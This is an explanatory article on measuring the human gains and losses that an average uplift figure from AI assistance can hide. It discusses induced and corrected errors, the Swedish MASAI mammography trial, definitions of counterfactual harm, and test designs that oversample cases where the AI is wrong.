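# Measuring the harm that average gains from AI assistance can hide

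## How an average gain can contain a loss

People increasingly make decisions with advice from an AI system. A radiologist sees a suspicion score beside a mammogram, or a doctor types a patient's symptoms into a chatbot. Researchers want to know how much better or worse people do with the advice than they would have done alone, which cannot be determined from the system's accuracy by itself. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, had a median score of 76%, and those without it had a median of 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%.

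Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes people's performance, compared with doing the same work without it. The word suggests an improvement, but the change can be zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the term "human uplift study" a misnomer for this reason. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such experiments, recommends "treatment effect" instead, which doesn't imply a direction.

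The results inform decisions about releasing and regulating AI systems, but the studies are often small. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them, 15 of which were randomised trials. The median study had 110 participants, which is enough to estimate a large overall difference but usually too few to learn much about who gained and who lost.

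### The average effect

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, and researchers then subtract the mean result of the group without it from the mean result of the group with it. Chance matters because people who choose a tool for themselves differ from people who don't. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) includes a simulation with 500 patients and a treatment that lowers their outcomes by about half a point on average. If a doctor knows how each patient will respond and treats only those the treatment won't hurt, the treated group scores 2.17 points higher than the untreated group. If the doctor flips a coin to decide whom to treat instead, the difference is −0.55, which is close to the true effect.

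The reasoning rests on potential outcomes, a notation that the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923. Take a case i, meaning one decision by one person on one task. Let Yᵢ(1) be the outcome if the person has assistance and Yᵢ(0) the outcome if the person works alone, and score a right decision 1 and a wrong one 0. The effect of assistance on that case is

τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

This is +1 for a corrected error, where the person decides rightly with assistance and would have been wrong without it. It is −1 for an induced error, where the person decides wrongly with assistance and would have been right without it. Otherwise it is 0. The average effect is the mean over all n cases:

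average effect = (1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)] = mean outcome with assistance − mean outcome without it

We can never observe τᵢ directly, because each person decides a case either with the advice or without it, so half of the outcomes in the full table are always missing. Randomisation still lets us estimate the average effect, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, and each group supplies an estimate of one mean. The individual effects remain unknown. A tool that corrects 10 errors in every 100 decisions and induces none has the same average effect, 10 percentage points, as a tool that corrects 25 and induces 15. It is also easy to construct a table in which the average effect is positive but fewer than half of the units benefit, an exercise Ding sets for students.

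The notation also rests on two assumptions that the statistician Donald Rubin spelled out in 1980. One person's outcome must not depend on whether other people have the tool, and the tool must be the same for everyone who gets it. AI systems make such assumptions harder to meet. Paskov and colleagues point out that developers may update a model during a study, and that AI is now so common in ordinary work that it is hard to keep a control group away from it. If people in the control group use a similar assistant, the two groups become more alike, and the trial will tend to understate the tool's effects, good or bad.

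### Splitting the average by whether the advice is right

Now sort the cases by whether the assistant's advice is right. A case on which the advice is wrong is a misleading case. The sum of all the individual effects is the sum over the cases with right advice plus the sum over the misleading cases. Dividing by n gives

average effect = p × (average effect where the advice is right) + (1 − p) × (average effect where the advice is wrong)

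where p is the share of cases with right advice. Ding gives the same identity for any division of a population in two. Suppose that right advice raises people's accuracy by G and wrong advice lowers it by L. Then

average effect = p × G − (1 − p) × L

The average effect is the share of cases with right advice times the gain on those cases, minus the share with wrong advice times the loss on those cases. This is arithmetic, so it holds however people respond to advice. If assistance helps on both kinds of case, it must help on average. But the average can also be positive when assistance causes a very large loss on misleading cases, provided that those cases are rare enough.

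In an invented example, an assistant advises on 1,000 cases and is right on 850 of them. Without the advice, people decide 75% of those 850 cases correctly and 65% of the other 150. With it, the figures are 92% and 35%. The counts in the table are expected values, so some include half an error.

| Cases | Number | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with advice | Errors alone | Errors with advice | Net change in errors |
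|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 850 | 75% | 92% | 212.5 | 68 | −144.5 |
| Advice wrong (misleading) | 150 | 65% | 35% | 52.5 | 97.5 | +45 |
| All | 1,000 | 73.5% | 83.45% | 265 | 165.5 | −99.5 |

The average effect is 0.85 × 17 − 0.15 × 30 = 9.95 percentage points. A paper could correctly report a ten-point rise in accuracy even though, on the misleading cases, people go from being right about two times in three to about one time in three.

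Both changes in the last column are net changes. On the misleading cases, induced errors outnumber corrected errors by 45, so there are at least 45 induced errors and possibly more. With data like these, we can usually bound the fraction harmed (the share of all decisions that are induced errors) but not measure it exactly.

The average effect is a weak check on what happens when the assistant is wrong. It would still be a gain of 4.7 points even if people followed every piece of wrong advice and their accuracy on the 150 misleading cases fell by 65 points to zero. If the loss stayed at 30 points, the assistant could be wrong on 36% of cases before the average effect reached zero. A more accurate assistant, right on 95% of cases, would raise the average gain to 14.65 points with G and L unchanged, but people would still do 30 points worse on misleading cases than they would have alone. People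 might also check a more reliable assistant less often, which would increase L, though that is a claim about behaviour and does not follow from the identity.

The tool in the example may still be a good one. If all errors are equally harmful, 99.5 fewer errors per thousand cases is a large benefit. The split matters if errors on misleading cases do more harm than other errors, or if a different design could keep the gain and reduce the loss. A reader who has only the average cannot tell whether either is true. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that an average effect can be near zero while some subgroups see large effects in either direction. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by researchers who ran an experiment with nurses and intensive-care cases, gives a similar warning.

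To fill in such a table, researchers need the correct answer to every case. They also need to know what the assistant advised, or would have advised, on each one, including the cases people decided alone. This is fairly easy for software that reads images, because researchers can run it on the unaided group's images without showing the group the output. It is harder for a chatbot, because its answer depends on what the user asks, and an unaided person asks nothing. Unless the researchers write the advice in advance, there may be no fact about whether a given case in the unaided group is a misleading one.

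### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, one of the largest randomised trials of AI assistance, tested its use in breast screening. The trial randomised 105,934 women in Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images, which is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system scored the images first. One radiologist then read examinations with a score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. The trial therefore compared standard double reading with a combination of AI assistance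 and, for most women, one fewer radiologist.

Screening found 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). In both groups, the radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Sánchez also cites an earlier analysis of the same trial, which found that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, which is 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had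 designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior, which required ruling out a rate more than 20% higher. The upper limit of 18% is just within that margin. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported reading does not let many more cancers through overall, but does not establish that it lets fewer through.

Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers gives about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.8 in the control group. Randomisation should have put roughly the same number of cancers in each group. Most of the extra cancers found with AI therefore have no counterpart among the control group's interval cancers. They look like tumours that neither screening nor symptoms had yet revealed in the control group. Some will be dangerous cancers that the radiologists caught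 early, and some may be cancers that would never have caused trouble. None of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez notes, so the trial doesn't show how many are of each kind.

By the standards of the field, this is still strong evidence that AI assistance improved screening on average in one national programme. But the trial cannot show how many cancers radiologists missed because of the AI, since each woman's images were read under only one arrangement. With about 53,000 women in each group, the published rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Two unaided radiologists might have caught some of the 82, but they did not read those images. Suppose, for illustration, that standard reading would have left 93 interval cancers in either group. The AI arrangement might then have prevented 11 and added none, or prevented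 41 and added 30. The trial would find 82 in both cases, so its results cannot distinguish between them.

Every trial that puts each case through a single arrangement has this design limit. Nothing in the Swedish results points to hidden harm, but the limit makes that absence of evidence less reassuring than it might seem. Sánchez observes that researchers usually size their trials to detect benefit and seldom to detect harm, and values the interval-cancer result because so few trials of diagnostic AI follow patients to such an outcome.

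A randomised trial could still estimate the loss on misleading cases, even though it could not identify the women affected. Researchers could run the software on the control group's images afterwards, pick out the cancers it scored low, and compare how often radiologists found such cancers in the two groups. Gommers and colleagues instead break down their results by age, breast density and type of cancer. The advantage of AI-supported reading was consistent across age and density. It held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

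### Reading the same images twice

Some experiments test the same cases with and without AI. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists assess 758 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. Half of the women had cancer. The radiologists found 307 of the 379 cancers without AI and 284 with it, a net loss of 23. Because the images were the same, the researchers could also count the changes in each direction. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed.

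On the same images, the radiologists got much better at clearing healthy women, with correct decisions rising from 255 to 326 out of 379. Overall accuracy rose from 74% to 80%, even though the share of cancers found fell from 81% to 75%. Anyone who saw only the overall accuracy would have missed that loss.

The figures should not be applied to ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that their readers gradually noticed how common cancer was in the set and became more willing to flag an image, whereas the AI's threshold was set for a normal screening population. The AI's advice moved them back towards that threshold.

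A radiologist who looks at the same image again six weeks later may also decide differently with no AI involved. Ding discusses the equivalent mistake with aspirin. Someone whose headache persisted on a day without the drug and went away on a day with it has not observed both potential outcomes for one occasion, because the person before and the person after are two separate units. Some of the 39 lost cancers and 16 gained ones are presumably due to ordinary inconsistency. The radiologists would have had to read the images twice without AI as well to find out how many.

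## Deciding what counts as harm

Suppose the radiologists had also read the images twice without AI, and everyone agreed that AI had made them miss 39 cancers and detect 16 others they would have missed. People could still disagree about whether it did harm. With AI, the same readers also correctly cleared 71 more healthy women. On that set of images, where half of the women had cancer, the net loss of 23 cancers outweighs the 71 avoided false alarms only if a missed cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Any evaluator has to judge how bad one kind of error is compared with the other. A separate question is whether an error is worse because the tool caused it, and statisticians disagree about whether that should count at all.

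### Two definitions

Let u(Y) be the utility of an outcome, a number that expresses how good it is. A tool does counterfactual harm in a case if the outcome with the tool is worse than the outcome the same case would have had without it. Across a population, the amount of counterfactual harm is the probability

P(Y(1) < Y(0))

If decisions are simply right or wrong, this is the fraction harmed. Expected-utility harm applies to a group rather than a case. A tool does expected-utility harm if

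E[u(Y(1))] < E[u(Y(0))]

where E stands for the mean over the group. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, call this interventionist harm, because an experiment that assigns people to one arrangement or the other can reveal it. Almost every tool does some counterfactual harm, since a single induced error is enough. It does expected-utility harm only if the group ends up worse off overall.

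The two are closely related. When decisions are right or wrong, those that come out the same either way cancel, which leaves

average effect = P(benefit) − P(harm)

where P(benefit) is the share of corrected errors and P(harm) is the share of induced errors. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, prove the equivalent for graded outcomes: the change in mean utility equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. So an evaluator who counts benefits and harms equally will make the same decisions as one who looks only at the mean. They can disagree once the evaluator multiplies harms by some weight w greater than 1, and accepts the tool only if

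P(benefit) > w × P(harm)

The tool from the previous section corrects 25 errors in every 100 decisions and induces 15, for an average gain of 10 points. An evaluator with w = 1 accepts it, but one with w = 2 rejects it, because the 15 induced errors then count as 30, which is more than the 25 corrected. The tool's break-even ratio is 25/15, or about 1.7. It does net harm if an induced error is more than that many times as bad as an uncorrected one. A tool that corrects 10 errors and induces none has the same average effect, but it is accepted at any weight. To apply the rule, an evaluator needs the two counts separately, and an ordinary trial usually gives only limits on them, which Nathan Kallus worked out for this purpose in 2022.

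### Why an induced error might count for more

Richens and colleagues start from a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, so their mean utility is the same if only survival matters. By the researchers' account, doctors nevertheless favour treatment 1 because it kills nobody who would have lived without it. Half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered on their own, so its counterfactual harm is 10%, against zero for treatment 1.

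The disease causes the deaths in one case and the doctor causes them in the other, and Richens and colleagues think this difference matters ethically. They read "first, do no harm" as putting a doctor's duty not to harm patients ahead of the duty to help them. They follow what they describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy, on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. On this argument, a patient who is misdiagnosed because the doctor followed bad AI advice has a complaint that other misdiagnosed patients lack, because the doctor would have got it right without the tool the hospital brought in.

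Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue from the patient's point of view. If 10% of patients in a trial die with a drug and 10% die without it, the drug might have no effect on deaths, or it might save 10% of people and kill a different 10%. A policy-maker may regard these as equivalent, but Mueller and Pearl argue that patients would not. If the drug also relieved pain for a while, everyone would be happy to take the harmless version, but people who could bear the pain would be afraid to take the other.

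However, a patient who doesn't know which group she belongs to has a 10% chance of dying under either description, whether or not she takes the drug. If she cares only about survival and pain, she should take it in both cases. The difference between the descriptions gives her a reason to refuse only if she can learn something about her own response, or if she minds dying from the drug more than dying from the disease.

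Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that medicine works by the counterfactual definition. Withholding a treatment from a patient it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to a patient it would save. Valuing the first more means treating errors of commission as worse than errors of omission. In medical ethics, the usual question is whether a doctor followed a standard of due care. Doctors often accept a new treatment as a standard of care once trials show that it is non-inferior to the old one, even though some patients may do worse on it than they would have on the old one. The Swedish mammography trial used a non-inferiority test, which AI-supported reading could have passed even if it had added some interval cancers while preventing others.

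In American malpractice cases, courts consider whether a patient would have been fine "but for" the doctor's actions. As Sarvet and Stensrud read the law, a doctor is liable only if it is nearly certain that the patient would do badly with the treatment and well without it. When a doctor can know that, average outcomes for such patients already show the harm, and the two definitions agree.

### What the evaluator compares the tool with

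Harm is always relative to some alternative. For an AI tool, that might be a person working alone, two people working together, or the software already in use. Richens and colleagues let the evaluator choose this baseline. They suggest a placebo for judging a medicine and standard clinical practice for judging whether a decision was negligent.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, object to using "no treatment" as the baseline, because a doctor who treats nobody then harms nobody. Under that baseline, someone minimising harm would leave patients untreated, though half would die, rather than give them treatment 2, which 80% survive. Beckers and colleagues instead compare all the available options and take a cure as the normal outcome. Treatment 1 then harms the 16% of patients who die on it but would have lived on treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms 20%, because it causes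 every death that follows it. Treatment 1 still harms fewer patients, but the gap is much smaller than under the no-treatment baseline, where the figures were 0% and 10%.

Changing the baseline changes the size of each option's effect. It does not change which option is best for an evaluator who maximises mean utility, but it can for one who gives extra weight to harm. The tool that corrects 25 errors and induces 15 is an example when w = 2. A hospital that works without the tool rejects it, as before. A hospital that already uses the tool keeps it, because withdrawal would make 15 decisions better and 25 worse, and the 25 count as 50 after weighting. The two hospitals have the same evidence and values but reach opposite conclusions because they measure harm from different baselines.

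### When avoiding harm costs lives

Suppose option A saves ten people who would otherwise have died and kills two who would have lived, while option B saves seven and kills nobody. Compared with doing nothing, A leaves eight more people alive and B leaves seven more. An evaluator who minimises counterfactual harm picks B, although one more person dies than under A. An evaluator who gives each death caused w times the weight of each life saved also picks B if w is more than 1.5, because A's score of 10 − 2w is then less than B's score of 7.

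Sarvet and Stensrud show that this is a general feature of the approach. Maximising a utility that puts extra weight on harm amounts to minimising deaths with added limits on how many people the treatment may kill or fail to save. Those limits either make no difference or push the choice towards an option with more deaths. The increase in deaths can be large. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) use Mueller and Pearl's example of a drug that saves 49% of men and kills 21%, so that 49% survive with the drug and 21% survive without it. If a death from the drug counts three times as much as a life saved, the weighted harm of 63 exceeds the benefit of 49. The doctor therefore withholds the drug, and 28 more men in every hundred die. Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" and say that nobody should use it in practice.

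A defender can coherently reply that some deaths are worse than others, and that a person may reasonably accept more deaths overall in order to cause fewer. But if nobody can tell in advance who the two victims of option A are, every patient has a better chance of survival with A than with B, and it is hard to see on whose behalf the evaluator is choosing B. Anyone can count the total deaths, but Sarvet and Stensrud add that nobody ever learns which patients a treatment killed in this sense, so nobody can check directly whether a policy designed to spare them has worked.

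These arguments support giving corrected and induced errors equal weight as the starting point for a study of AI assistance. An evaluator who wants to give induced errors more weight should state how many additional errors this could mean accepting. For example, rejecting the tool that corrects 25 errors and induces 15 means accepting 10 more errors in every 100 decisions.

### Choices that go round in a circle

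A different problem arises when there are more than two options and outcomes come in degrees. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) give an example, with invented figures, of three ways to manage latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. They rank six outcomes from worst to best: death (1), extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), latent tuberculosis (4), a cure with side effects (5) and a cure without them (6).

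| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1): 1/6 of patients | Latent tuberculosis (4): 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant (2): 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5): 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant (3): 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6): 1/6 |

The first comparison is between strong antibiotics and no treatment. The half of patients whom strong antibiotics cure do better than they would have untreated, and so do any uncured patients who would have died untreated. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients therefore benefit, depending on how many of the uncured would have died untreated, and the others do worse. An evaluator who switches whenever at least as many people benefit as lose will switch to strong antibiotics.

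Comparing weak antibiotics with strong ones gives the same limits. Everyone who would have developed the extensively resistant form on strong antibiotics does better on weak ones, and so may some of those whom strong antibiotics would have cured. The evaluator therefore switches again, to weak antibiotics. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment, so after the next comparison the evaluator returns to no treatment, the starting point. If a patient's outcomes under the three options are independent, strong antibiotics beat no treatment for 58% of patients, weak antibiotics beat strong ones for 58%, and no treatment beats weak antibiotics for 69%.

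The circle arises because the evaluator counts how many people are better or worse off but ignores by how much, so being saved from death counts the same as being spared side effects. Mean utility takes the size of each change into account and gives each option a single score, so it can't produce a circle. If utility is just the outcome's rank, all three options score 3.5. Choosing the utilities is still difficult. Sawant and Stensrud give one plausible-looking set that ranks strong antibiotics best and no treatment worst, and another that reverses the order.

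The example is a weaker objection to Richens and colleagues, who measure the size of harm and compare every option with one fixed baseline. Their method also gives each option a single score. The example is directed at the simpler practice of counting winners and losers while the baseline changes. The circle also cannot arise if decisions are only right or wrong and harms and benefits count equally, because the comparison then reduces to a difference in accuracy. It could arise in a study that grades the quality of people's work and compares several versions of an assistant in pairs by the share of people who did better with each.

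### Mueller and Pearl's commentary and the rejoinder

In a 2023 commentary replying to Sarvet and Stensrud, Mueller and Pearl argued that decision-makers need counterfactual reasoning to detect some harms. They used the drug example that Dawid and Senn had used. In a randomised trial, the drug raises survival from 21% to 49% among both men and women, so the trial shows no difference in its effect between the sexes. A survey then finds that 70% of each sex take the drug when free to choose. Among men, 70% of those who take it survive, as do 70% of those who avoid it. Among women, the figures are 27% and 70%.

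Combining the trial with the survey gives the survival rate for each kind of man, with and without the drug. Men who would choose the drug make up 70% of the total, and 70% of them survive with it. These survivors are 49% of all men, which equals the survival rate in the treated group, so none of the men who would have avoided the drug can have survived on it. The same reasoning applied to the untreated group gives the survival rate without the drug for men who would have chosen it.

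| Men | Share | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Would avoid the drug | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 49% | 21% |

The drug kills 21% of men, all of whom would have avoided it if given the choice. The same calculation shows that it kills no women. Mueller and Pearl concluded that an analysis based on average effects would miss the danger to men.

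Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the comparison was unfair because Mueller and Pearl had used the survey only in the counterfactual analysis. The table above contains only average outcomes, and it shows that the drug lowers survival by 70 points among men who would avoid it. This is expected-utility harm to a group that a doctor could identify by asking. Sarvet and Stensrud then prove a general result for outcomes such as death or survival. When the trial and survey data can be combined, a counterfactual analysis can establish that some harm occurred if and only if an average-effect analysis can establish harm, either overall or among people with a particular treatment preference.

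The rejoinder is right about detection, but two kinds of analysis that detect the same harms can still weight them differently, so the proof doesn't settle whether w should be greater than 1. The method also relies on the strong assumptions that the people in the trial and the survey come from the same population, and that a drug works the same way whether a patient chose it or a researcher assigned it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on this.

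### Harm to people who can be identified beforehand

The drug example is persuasive largely because a doctor could find out who is in danger. That matters even to an evaluator who weighs harms and benefits equally. If every man gets the drug, 49% survive. If only those who would choose it get it, 70% survive, because the others survive at their usual rate. An evaluator with w = 3, who would otherwise have withheld the drug from everyone, would also give it only to the men who would choose it, because it harms none of them and helps none of the others.

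Sarvet and Stensrud define expected-utility harm by comparing mean utilities among patients who share the features that a doctor knows before treatment and can use to predict whether it will help. A doctor therefore does this kind of harm by giving a treatment to someone whose group does worse with it on average, even if the treatment helps most people.

The same reasoning applies to AI assistance. Suppose that an assistant raises accuracy by 12 points on 900 ordinary scans and lowers it by 20 points on 100 scans of patients with implants. The average gain is 8.8 points. If the hospital switches the assistant off for patients with implants, the average gain rises to 10.8 points. Even an evaluator who cares only about the total therefore has reason to look for groups that do worse with the assistant. The evaluator cannot simply group together the cases where the advice is wrong, because nobody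 knows that it is wrong when it appears. The evaluator needs a feature that people or software can recognise at the time, such as an implant, and that is associated with bad advice or with poor responses to it.

Identifiable harm also raises a question of fairness. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Most people would feel quite differently about the two policies if one harmed only members of a single disadvantaged group and the other harmed people at random. A simple sum cannot explain this difference, because the total harm is the same. An evaluator can share this concern without believing that induced errors are worse than uncorrected ones, because the concern would apply equally if the tool had failed to help the same group.

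## Choosing test cases on which the assistant is wrong

To measure how wrong advice affects people, researchers need cases on which the assistant is wrong, and a test set that copies ordinary work may contain very few. If an assistant is wrong on 5% of cases and researchers draw 40 at random, they will get two wrong cases on average, and about one set in eight will contain none.

Enlarging a study makes its estimate of the harm more precise, but only slowly. The invented assistant from the first section raised people's accuracy from 75% to 92% where its advice was right and lowered it from 65% to 35% where its advice was wrong. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 independent decisions with this assistant and 1,000 without it. If the assistant is wrong on 5% of cases, each group includes only 50 decisions on those cases. The 95% confidence interval for the 30-point loss then runs from about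 11 points to 49, while the interval for the gain on the other cases extends only about 3 points either way.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) has a similar imbalance. With a language model's help, the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician took the advice 64.3% of the time (confidence interval 56.9% to 71.4%). When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time (confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%). The second interval is nearly twice as wide, probably because there were fewer such decisions. Physicians may have given up right answers anywhere from about a fifth to about half of the time.

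### Oversampling and reweighting

The remedy is to put more misleading cases into the test than ordinary work contains, and to report the results for right and wrong advice separately. Researchers can then work out the average effect for any error share, meaning the share of cases in use on which the assistant is wrong. If e is the error share, G the gain where the advice is right and L the loss where it is wrong, then

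average effect in use = (1 − e) × G − e × L

This is the identity from the first section, except that e now comes from outside the test set. If researchers made half of the test cases misleading and simply averaged the results, the invented assistant would have an average effect of (17 − 30)/2 = −6.5 points, and a useful tool would look harmful. With G = 17 and L = 30, reweighting gives these results per 1,000 cases:

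| Error share in use | Average effect | Errors removed where advice is right | Errors added where advice is wrong | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +14.65 points | 161.5 | 15 | 146.5 |
| 15% | +9.95 points | 144.5 | 45 | 99.5 |
| 30% | +2.9 points | 119 | 90 | 29 |

Each extra percentage point in the share of cases on which the assistant is wrong lowers the average effect by 0.47 points, because it replaces cases on which people gain 17 points with cases on which they lose 30. The added errors are net figures, as before.

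If half of the 1,000 decisions in each group are on misleading cases, the confidence interval for the loss narrows to about 24 to 36 points. However, the estimate of the average effect becomes less precise. At an error share of 5%, its margin of error grows from about 3.2 points to 4.3. A study that needs only the average should therefore draw its cases at the natural rate.

The same method works for more than two kinds of case. Researchers estimate the effect on each kind, multiply it by that kind's share of cases in actual use and add up the results. In a screening study, for example, they might separate cancers that the software misses from healthy women whom it flags. Radiologists may find it easier to dismiss a false alarm than to find a cancer that the software missed, and a single figure for L would hide that difference.

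Reweighting assumes that G and L stay the same when the error share changes, which may be false. People who notice that an assistant is wrong half the time will probably trust it less. In the mammogram study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, readers seemed to change their behaviour because cancer was so common in the test set. Suppose the assistant made so many errors in a test that participants became wary, which reduced the loss from 30 points to 20. The reweighted average at an error share of 5% would rise only from 14.65 points to 15.15, but the study would understate the loss on misleading cases by a third.

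A safer design keeps each person's share of wrong advice close to the realistic level and recruits more people, each of whom sees one or two misleading cases that vary from person to person. This is expensive. A cheaper check is to randomise participants to sets of cases with different shares of wrong advice and see whether the loss changes.

### Errors the system really makes

Researchers can find real errors by running the system on many cases with known answers and keeping the ones it gets wrong. Participants then see mistakes the system makes, in its own wording and with its usual confidence. But the researchers still choose which mistakes to use, and their choice can make the loss look larger or smaller than it would be in practice.

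The best-known example is an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). Some consultants worked alone, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 with a short overview of how to prompt it. The researchers gave 385 consultants product-development tasks that they expected GPT-4 to do well. They gave the other 373 a business case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, which they made by revising the kind of case the firm uses in job interviews several times. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential to grow. The case included a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the accompanying interview notes pointed to a different brand than the spreadsheet did.

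On the product tasks, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the work and were about 25% faster. Graders rated their work over 40% higher in the working paper and about 32% higher in the version that *Organization Science* published in March 2026, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary by Harvard's D3 Institute. On the brand case, 84.5% of consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the overview.

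The consultants with AI also finished the brand case faster, and graders rated the quality of their recommendations higher, by 18% with GPT-4 alone and 25% with GPT-4 and the overview. The ratings were higher whether consultants had chosen the right brand or the wrong one. A study that graded only the quality of the recommendations would therefore have recorded a gain on a task where AI made people less likely to choose the right brand.

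The experiment shows that access to a capable model can make skilled people worse at a realistic task, but not how often that happens. Dell'Acqua and colleagues looked for a task at which consultants would excel and GPT-4 would struggle, which made a large loss more likely. Wrong advice can only lower accuracy by making people miss answers they would otherwise have got right, and these consultants would have been right 84.5% of the time. If people working alone are right on only 40% of the cases that a system gets wrong, their accuracy on those cases can fall by at most 40 percentage points. The consultants could also question GPT-4 freely, so they did not all receive the same wrong answer. Because the brand case was built around a 2023 model's weaknesses, a current model might well solve it.

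Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) chose cases that were hard for doctors, without selecting for cases the assistant would get wrong. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 family doctors from the Madrid region each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from a pool of 40 cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. Its manufacturer, Medsys AI, provided the licence and is among the authors' affiliations. With the assistant, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three best guesses in an estimated 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.7 to 22.6 percentage points.

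The assistant also ran in the background during the other 120 consultations, where the doctors could not see it. The researchers therefore knew what it suggested in both groups, which is hard to know with a chatbot that responds only when asked. The solution is imperfect because the assistant also suggested questions for the doctor to ask, which may have changed the conversations it based its diagnoses on.

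The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 assisted consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of those (57%). That percentage overstates how often the assistant misled doctors, because the same symptoms often led both the assistant and the doctors to the wrong disease. In the 120 unaided consultations, the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 47, and doctors who had never seen it made the same mistake in 19 of those (40%).

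After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, doctors agreed with the assistant's wrong suggestions 17 percentage points more often when they could see them (confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8). Although the assistant was wrong in more than a third of the consultations, there were too few of these cases to establish whether seeing the suggestions increased agreement. Agreement also doesn't directly measure harm, because a doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the assistant's wrong diagnosis has made no additional error.

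Cases chosen for their difficulty need reweighting too. In an exploratory analysis, Cusacovich and colleagues found that the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of the cases and lowered it by 8 points on the easiest quarter. If ordinary practice consists mostly of easy cases, the average benefit there could be much smaller than 12 points, or even negative. However, they measured difficulty by how badly the unaided doctors in the same trial did. A case on which those doctors did badly by chance would seem both harder and more improved by AI than it really was, so the true difference between hard and easy cases is probably smaller.

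### Errors that experimenters plant

Researchers can also write the wrong advice themselves. This lets them give half the participants right advice on a case and the other half wrong advice on the same case. Because the case is identical, any difference in accuracy between the two groups must come from the advice or from chance.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious an image looks. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, but the researchers deliberately made them wrong for 12 of the next 40.

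| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

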